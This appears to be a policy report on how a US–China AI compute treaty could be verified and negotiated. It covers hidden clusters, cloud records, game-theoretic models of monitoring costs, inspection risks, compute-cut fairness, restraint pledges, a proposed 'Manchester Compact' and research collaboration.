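Operators can hide a site in several ways. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could run under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, and that an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use. A government may also have chips at a military base that it refuses to open. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that this is a problem even if the government is honest, because its rival cannot confirm that the base contains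 nothing prohibited.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the cap. Proposed caps on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach these caps, assuming each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
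| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷, but one a tenth of that size could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in a month. High caps are therefore much easier to verify, but they permit more capable and possibly more dangerous models.

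### Compute rented abroad

A company can also train a model in another country's data centre, as Chinese companies did before the American rule of November 2026. That rule begins to apply at about 760 H200s, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. A cap that covered only computing on a country's own territory would therefore be easy to evade.

Cloud providers already record the chips, hours and network capacity that each customer uses, for billing. Ansari judges that monitoring these records is possible now, and that identity checks on large customers will be possible soon. Software can recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

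The greater difficulty is combining the records. A customer can divide a job among several providers or countries, so that no single provider sees a large run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. Someone must add up the pieces and decide whose they are. If an American-owned data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the American and Chinese governments must agree which country's limit the work counts towards. Malaysia must also agree to share the records, although it may not be party to the original bargain.

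### When developers need less compute

A compute cap limits capability only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations when the agreement begins. Two years later it would take about 10²⁴ at the slower rate and 3 × 10²¹ at the faster one. At the faster rate, 100 H100s could do the work in less than a day. Both governments could obey the cap while their companies developed the capability it was meant to prevent.

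States could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters. Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, makes this harder because several small clusters can do the work of a large one.

The governments could also restrict research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and automated review of laboratories' code. Experiments are hard to detect from the compute they use. About half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s. But many promising ideas fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

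People may be easier to monitor than small experiments. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, few enough to interview regularly. But this advantage shrinks as AI systems do more of the research, because an operator can copy a system many times without hiring anyone.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Verification has to make cheating less attractive than compliance, at a cost both governments will accept, but it does not have to catch every violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much monitoring this would take and how long it would remain affordable.

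In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to respond. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, because the follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. Gan assumes that the follower also has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader.

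Each government's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1. Control over the strategic outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out alone.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
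| It advances and the rival does not answer | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

If one government discovers the other's secret advance within the response window, it can resume its own development and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It will therefore resume, and the cheating government will also get only 1.0. If the discovery comes too late, the cheating government gets 3.2.

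Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month while the cheating continues. The chance of no discovery during a window of *w* months is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. That is one finding every 31 months on average, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

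This standard looks attainable even though each method of finding hidden clusters is weak. For example, three independent methods that each had a 12 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within the year would together have a 32 per cent chance. But a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected that year 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, the two sides would need an average of 0.192 findings a month, six times the rate in this example.

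The two countries would not pay for that many findings. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times *m*, the number of findings a month. Each gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The 0.0319 needed at the start costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

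Monitoring that produces 0.0556 findings a month can deter cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Compute growth eventually makes the window shorter than that, even though the visible gap between the two countries does not change. The leader's best model stays the same during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and reaches that model sooner.

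| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than racing, so neither would agree to it. Late detection weakened tit-for-tat by delaying punishment. Here it can make punishment useless, because the cheating country has already caught up by the time it is detected.

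These dates depend on the assumptions used. The agreement holds only if a secret project would need at least the time shown in the middle column of the next table to succeed.

| Change to the example | Time needed (months) | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Governments take two months to respond | 8.89 | 10.9 |
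| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Equal compute, follower six months behind | 6.89 | Never starts |
| Equal capability and compute, 12-month lead decisive | 6.89 | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the two countries will pay for up to 0.111 findings a month, so a window of only 3.45 months is long enough. Support then lasts until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up. The model does not apply after that point.

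Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In the main example, the follower does less effective safety work than the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader and inspectors verify that it does, the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls by 32 per cent in Gan's simulation. This raises the payoff from joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more to prevent it, which extends support to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than about 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

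Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that depends on the leader's ideas slows down as it catches up, but one with strong research of its own does not. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can then start at the normal cost, though one could start at half that cost. If the two countries are equally capable, a country that cheats takes the lead at once, and the time left to respond depends on how large a lead would be decisive. There is too little time for any agreement if a six-month lead is decisive, but if it takes a 12-month lead, an agreement can be supported until month 12.4.

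If the stakes were unequal, with the leader expecting to win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from the pause and support would end at month 10.8. The follower's bargaining position therefore affects both how long an agreement lasts and what each side must concede.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values for survival and control in particular. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because growing compute shortens the response window in every version of the model that includes one.

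Racing remains an equilibrium even when the conditions hold. A government that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too, because pausing would give it a payoff of at most 1.0 and possibly only 0.6. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government must still expect the other to cooperate.

The results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be, and more fear of AI helps an agreement only up to a point. The payoffs assume that a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario that supplies the model's technical assumptions puts the chance at 80 per cent. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing, so its threat to race is not believable until six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. Support then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance is 28 per cent, the threat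 is believable from the start, but a pause gains so little that support ends almost immediately.

A more basic objection is that catching up with a paused leader may not be worth much. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen AI system, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The model applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a government could use it to gain a military advantage. The model also leaves out false findings, which the power-meter tests suggest would be common.

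### What inspectors would learn

Gan's monitoring costs include money and staff but not the secrets a country reveals when it lets a rival inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspection, yet states often refuse.

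Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Under what they call the transparency requirement, monitoring must be likely enough to detect a violation to deter one. Under the security requirement, it must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But no level of access meets both requirements when inspections reveal too much else.

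In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers' most successful agreement limited large warships, which they could count through espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise limited mainly weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the 1987 missile treaty after they came to see the risk of exposure as mild.

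AI is a difficult case by these standards. The trade-off is worse when the restricted activity is small, resembles civilian work or takes place alongside other secret activities. Large data centres are easy to see, but Daley observes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks a training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

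A small extension of Gan's arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose each government loses 0.3 in security by opening its data centres, in addition to the cost of monitoring. The most monitoring each will accept falls from 0.0556 to 0.0444 findings a month, the required window rises to 8.6 months, and support ends at about month 12 instead of 18.9. If the loss exceeds 0.64, no agreement can start. This still understates Coe and Vaynman's point, because more intrusive monitoring would reveal more that the rival might exploit.

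Engineers have proposed several ways to confirm compliance while revealing little else. A power meter outside the building records no code or data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can answer users' questions but cannot exchange enough data to join a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits without reading any code. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive records in secure clusters, using devices that both sides have vetted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still only schematic.

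Daley doubts that such tools can remove the problem. Cryptographers can limit what a single proof reveals, but a rival can combine many harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring data and power records. It can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

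Technology also cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable, or how many inspections are enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Article VII of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch off the chips at any site where no verification method satisfies both sides, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Inspecting idle chips would reveal little about a country's research. But idle chips earn no money and have no military use, so governments would be most reluctant to accept this remedy at secret sites, which are also where their rivals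 would most want it.

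## What is a fair exchange when one side leads and only two countries matter most?

Inspections can show whether two governments are keeping to a limit, but the governments must first agree on one. Agreement is hard when the United States has several times as much compute as China. A step that appears equal can require one country to give up a small part of its compute and the other to give up most of its own.

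### How far ahead is the United States?

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but its share of compute is much lower because many of those chips are less powerful.

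China cannot quickly make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in their compute. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at about seven to one. The lead in months is a commentator's judgement, but it is surprisingly short for such a large advantage in compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would need about 21 months of progress to train an equally good model.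 Chinese laboratories must be making up much of the difference in other ways, or American laboratories must be using only part of their country's compute to train their best models.

### Equal cuts, equal percentages and equal ceilings

Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15. These invented numbers are close to the shares Epoch AI estimated for May 2025. The next table compares three limits that negotiators could describe as equal.

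| Limit | United States | China | American loss | Chinese loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | – | – | 5 to 1 |
| Each cuts 10 units | 65 | 5 | 13% | 67% | 13 to 1 |
| Each cuts 20 per cent | 60 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 5 to 1 |
| Neither may exceed 15 units | 15 | 15 | 80% | 0% | 1 to 1 |

American negotiators would prefer the cut of 10 units, which takes two-thirds of China's compute and a much smaller share of their own. Chinese negotiators would prefer the ceiling, which would not require them to give up anything on the day they sign. Both sides could object to the obvious compromise, a 20 per cent cut. China would be agreeing to continue to have only a fifth as much compute as the United States. The United States would give up 15 units in return for China's 3, and its lead would shrink from 60 units to 48.

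Which of these comparisons matters depends partly on what the compute is for. A country that wants to run many copies of an AI system cares about the difference in units, because every extra unit runs more copies. For training, the ratio matters more if each doubling of compute improves a model by about the same amount. A ratio of five to one is a lead of 2.3 doublings, which the 20 per cent cut preserves and the cut of 10 units widens to 3.7. Training a frontier model may also require a minimum amount of compute. If the 5 units China would have left after the cut of 10 are below that minimum, the cut would remove China from the competition.

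The ceiling also prevents growth, so it is less one-sided than it first appears. If both countries would otherwise have doubled their compute within a year, China would be giving up 15 units by then and the United States 135. China would still have the better deal, but it would be giving up something in return for American restraint.

Negotiators would also argue about the starting figures. If they treated Epoch AI's more recent shares, 72 and 10, as units, a cut of 10 would leave China with no compute. They would have to decide whether to count chips or their computing power. If the limit covered the number of chips, each government would scrap its weakest ones first and lose a smaller share of its computing power than of its chips.

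Smuggling makes China's starting figure especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. If China declared only the other two-thirds and cut it by 20 per cent, its real total would fall by only about 13 per cent. If China declared everything, its officials would have to admit the smuggled chips exist, and American officials would have to accept them as part of China's legitimate starting point.

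### Trading unlike things

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by offering something else in return for restraint, much as the United States and China used minerals to bargain over export rules. Oye's *The Sterling-Dollar-Franc Triangle* (1985) examines monetary diplomacy between Britain, France and the United States from 1929 to 1937. Oye found that the three governments deliberately encouraged cooperation by combining separate issues, and by splitting large problems into smaller ones that they could settle at different times or with fewer countries. In the invented case, China could make up for its smaller cut by guaranteeing mineral supplies for as long as the United States kept to its larger one.

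Chips would be the most tempting compensation for China but the least suitable. If the United States compensated China for a cut of 10 units by selling it chips worth 10 units, China would be back at 15 and only the United States would have cut anything. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Tariff cuts or market access would not reverse China's cut, but they are even harder to value against compute.

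When governments link issues, bargaining power can also influence the terms of an exchange more than fairness does. Conybeare's *Trade Wars* (1985) describes a tariff war between France and Italy in the late nineteenth century, in which the weaker country had to make major concessions. China is in the weaker position on semiconductors, where Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to supply disruptions as the United States. The United States is in the weaker position on gallium and graphite.

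Bargaining power also changes over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. If China accepted a poor deal because it needed foreign memory, it would have less reason to renew that deal in 2028. But Nvidia would still be far ahead, because its chips get more computing out of the same memory and that advantage is growing.

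### Monitoring only the leader

Two governments could also agree to limit and inspect only the leading side. Scher and Thiergart describe such an agreement in one of three scenarios that they consider plausible but do not predict. In it, an American company working with the government develops an AI system that can do almost any job people do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the system. China fears that Americans will use it to develop AI far beyond human ability, and threatens war if they continue.

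To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. Inspectors work mostly in the United States because China has so little compute to monitor. Scher and Thiergart add that China might receive compensation, such as access to the previous generation of American models or a direct economic benefit from American growth.

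This avoids having to compare two cuts, since only one country makes a cut. But the exchange is strange, because the United States slows down, opens its data centres and perhaps pays as well, while China mainly refrains from attacking. American officials might accept that if they believed the threat, but they would also worry about rewarding it. China could threaten war again to get more, and so could any other nuclear power.

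The present American lead is also too short for a one-sided limit to last. If American developers slowed to half their usual pace and Chinese developers did not slow, a lead of six to nine months would disappear in 12 to 18 months. China might take somewhat longer to catch up if its laboratories had fewer new American ideas to learn from. Either way, the United States would soon want to inspect China too, and in Gan's model, near-equal rivals have the least time to answer cheating. One-sided monitoring therefore suits a leader that is years ahead, as the United States may be in the story.

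The compensation would need careful design. If Chinese users reached an older American model through American servers, the United States could cut them off after a breach, so the compensation would remain conditional on compliance, but it could not take back a copy of the model's parameters. And if the older model were better than anything China had, providing it would narrow the gap between the two countries. American officials could argue that the United States deserved compensation instead, because only its secrets would be exposed to a rival's inspectors.

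### Restraint by the leader alone

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise the United States could make without asking for a matching one. It would continue to develop AI but pledge never to use it to threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming military advantage. The pledge is meant to protect the United States, since a rival that expected to be at its mercy might attack first. Patell and Guest don't discuss reciprocity in Keohane's sense, but the pledge avoids the question of equivalence because the rival has nothing to match. The United States wants only one thing in return, which is for the rival not to start a war.

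The pledge is hard to make believable because a government that secretly intends to dominate its rivals would make the same one, since it also wants to avoid an attack before it is ready. Patell and Guest model this with a leader that is either restrained or aggressive and a rival that cannot tell which. Suppose that domination is worth 100 points to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that each side would lose 20 points in a war.

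If breaking the pledge would damage the leader's reputation by 30 points, an aggressive leader still gains 70 by breaking it. The penalty has to reach 100 before the rival can rely on the pledge. Giving up 30 points in advance as a sign of good faith is even less useful. An aggressive leader would do the same to avoid the war, then break the pledge and gain 100, so the rival would learn nothing from the gesture.

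Patell and Guest identify two reasons why ordinary penalties may be too small. AI could make a country so rich and powerful that sanctions or a bad reputation no longer mattered much to it. The country's intentions could also change, because elections bring in new leaders and power may change existing ones. Even a sincere pledge made in 2026 might therefore not reassure anyone about what the country would do in 2030.

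One of their more speculative remedies is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. In the invented case, the United States would have to place 60 of its 75 units abroad for a breach to reduce it to China's level. It could use all 75 in the meantime, so it would give up much less than it would under a cut. However, an aggressive government might try to recapture the chips as it attacked. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

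They also propose more conventional steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say before any first strike. They expect each step to be too weak alone but think several together might be enough. China may doubt that AI can deliver an overwhelming advantage, or that the United States would use one, in which case a modest increase in confidence could prevent an attack. If China were sure of both, these steps would probably fail.

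Even a fully believable pledge would not remove other dangers. The pledge concerns how the United States uses AI, so American laboratories could keep racing and might still cause an accident. Chinese laboratories would also have no new reason to slow down.

### Does it help to have only two players?

Writers on cooperation have usually considered a small number of players an advantage. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) lists the number of players as one of three conditions that affect whether states cooperate, along with their preferences and how much they expect to deal with each other in future. Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) uses nearly the same list. The usual reasoning is that a larger group has more trouble identifying who defected, punishing only that member and persuading anyone to take on the burden of punishing. Two states avoid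 all three problems. If American chips stop arriving in China, Chinese officials know which government to blame, and no third country will benefit from their retaliation without taking part in it.

But having only two players also makes relative gains more important. These are gains measured against a rival's, not by one's own improvement alone. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, expressed the idea in a formula in 1988:

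U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. Applied to the earlier compute cap, the formula increases both the temptation to defect and the fear of exploitation, but leaves mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1. The last column gives the weight on the next round (w) that tit-for-tat then requires.

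| Concern about falling behind (k) | Defect alone | Cooperate alone | Lowest w that sustains tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 15 | −10 | 0.92 |

Cooperation remains possible in every row, but the two governments must be more patient or respond to each other faster. Unequal deals are harder still to reach. Suppose a deal gives the United States 5 points and China 8. With k at 2, the United States values the deal at 5 − 2(8 − 5), or −1, and refuses it even though it would gain 5 points.

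Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this obstacle is greatest between two states and shrinks quickly as others join. Suppose a third state gets nothing from the same deal, and the United States compares itself with the average of its two rivals. That average gain is 4, so the deal is now worth 5 − 2(4 − 5), or 7. With nine rivals, it is worth about 13. A state that refuses a good bargain with one partner falls behind the other states that accept one.

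The argument that states worry less about relative gains when more countries take part is less encouraging for AI than it seems, because it depends on every rival being equally important. American officials worry far more about China's AI than about Brazil's, so adding thirty countries with little compute would barely reduce their concern. The kind of bargain matters more than the number of countries. A cut in compute changes the balance between the United States and China, but if they warn each other of accidents and so avoid the same disaster, neither falls behind.

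Two states also have little use for indirect reciprocity, because they have no third party to reward a good reputation. Other governments might notice if China refused to help the United States, but this would matter to China only if they could withhold something valuable enough. Suppose that China gives up 2 points by helping the United States and a smaller country can offer China help worth only 1. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, would then require the probability that others know China's record (q) to exceed 200 per cent, so no amount of publicity would make that reputation worth protecting.

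### Are there really only two?

The two-country picture is more accurate about where compute is located than about who controls it. The rest of the world has about 18 per cent of compute, almost twice China's share. Both countries depend on foreign suppliers, above all the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Even a superpower needs what such a supplier makes, so the supplier's government could reward and punish in a way that most third countries can't.

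Private companies own most of the compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. If the American government promised to cut 15 of the country's 75 units, it would have to divide the cut among competing companies, each of which would want the others to bear it. Epoch AI also judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so the United States might keep its promise by cutting other uses, with little effect on its leading developers.

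Companies that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, further complicate a fair exchange. Other countries can use and adapt these models without owning enough compute to train them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. A limit on new training runs would not affect models that people in dozens of countries have already downloaded.

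This doesn't require every company and country to join the first negotiation. Lipson's *Bankers' Dilemmas* (1985) describes how hundreds of banks renegotiated the debts of foreign governments. The large international banks dealt with one another constantly, so they could return favours and retaliate, and they agreed on common terms. Smaller banks were more likely to hold out, but the large banks brought them in through domestic business ties, occasionally with help from central banks.

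The United States and China could divide the work in a similar way, with each government responsible for the companies under its laws. That would work less well for countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres for both sides, and for Taiwan, whose exports the United States can influence but which China claims as its territory. A bargain between the two powers would therefore settle what they owe each other, but it would still need the consent of several others to work.

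### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed starting with a wider group. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree while it leads the Group of 20 (G20) in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) had reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Britain has little compute of its own, so it may find that role easier than either of the two leading countries would.

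The compact would have four parts, according to the British Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

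These proposals contain no quantities to match, so they avoid calculations about compute. Every member would accept the same duties, although those duties would fall mainly on countries with frontier laboratories. This is closer to diffuse than to specific reciprocity, though Burnham's office does not use those terms.

Wider membership could supply some of what two states lack. If twenty governments received the same incident reports, a country that concealed an accident would lose credibility with all of them, including some that supply its chips or host its data centres. The compact could also involve the companies more directly. Burnham discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before announcing the compact, and the Prime Minister's Office says he has asked AI companies to be open about their work and has offered to have the institute evaluate their models.

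However, a large group may agree only on principles. Conybeare's *Trade Wars* uses the tariff conflicts of the 1930s to show that cooperation is harder when outsiders can free ride. The compact has the same weakness, since a safer American model protects everyone, including those who don't help to check it. The announcement also does not specify a penalty for breaking the rules. And inspectors would have to apply standards to systems that nobody yet knows how to make reliably safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute said existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

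The G20 is also an imperfect match for the AI industry. It includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, is not a member in its own right. The two companies with the strongest hold over the supply of advanced chips would therefore have no home government among the full members.

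## Do rivals share AI science and safety research, and is it returned?

Members of a Manchester Compact would promise to share information about AI risks. American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal without any such promise. They write papers together, build on each other's models and meet to discuss safety. It is harder to tell whether each side gets back roughly what it gives, because hardly anyone tracks the exchange and the two governments disagree about what counts as a contribution.

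### Joint papers

Joint papers are the easiest part of this exchange to count. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and has stayed ahead since. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

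Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* gives a more recent count for AI as a whole, which the magazine *Wired* made with an AI coding tool. Of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, 141 had authors from both American and Chinese organisations, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent because the total number of papers grew faster.

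The share of joint work had been falling for some time. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in international machine learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to reduced collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford University figures showing that the two countries' joint AI publications roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021.

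The number of internationally co-authored papers can rise even as their share of all papers falls. According to Scientific American, the share of Chinese papers across all sciences with a foreign co-author peaked at 26.6 per cent in 2018 and then declined, mainly because a smaller share had American co-authors. But China's total output almost doubled over the next five years, so the number of papers with foreign co-authors still rose.

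Chinese researchers also need American partners less than they used to. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, and that by 2025 the average Chinese paper had more citations than the average American one. In joint projects across the sciences, the proportion of team leaders from Chinese institutions rose from 30 per cent in 2010–2012 to 45 per cent in 2023, according to Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists*. The partnership has therefore become more equal, but it now makes up a smaller part of Chinese science.

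Greater equality has not made the relationship easier. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China led 40 per cent of the articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society in New York. Yet Western organisations still run most of the leading conferences and journals. A scientist who helps organise NeurIPS wrote on a Chinese social network that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

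Counts of papers co-authored by American and Chinese researchers miss much of what the two countries gain from each other's openness. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, a team there published deep residual networks, a design that lets developers train models with many more layers, and laboratories around the world adopted it. Microsoft paid for the work and its rivals used it for free, but Microsoft's own researchers had used other people's published methods for years.

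### Models that anyone may download

Open-weight models are another large contribution, and Chinese companies have been more generous with them than American ones. Werbach (2025) observed in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories released their best models, while American frontier laboratories released weaker ones and kept their best for paying customers. Meta had been the main American exception but seemed to be moving away from open releases.

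American and Chinese researchers use each other's models. The *Wired* count found Meta's Llama in 106 NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors, and *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports Alibaba's Qwen in 63 papers with American authors. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says there that both countries benefit from being so closely connected.

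These two figures show that China and the United States each supply models that the other's researchers use, but not that China owes the United States anything. The figures depend on how many papers each country's researchers wrote, and a model that appears in a paper may be the basis of the work or only one of several compared. They also leave out companies, which can build products on a free model without publishing anything.

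### The science and technology agreement

The two governments also have a formal agreement on scientific cooperation, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. That December the governments amended it and renewed it for five years from the date it lapsed, so it is due to expire in August 2029.

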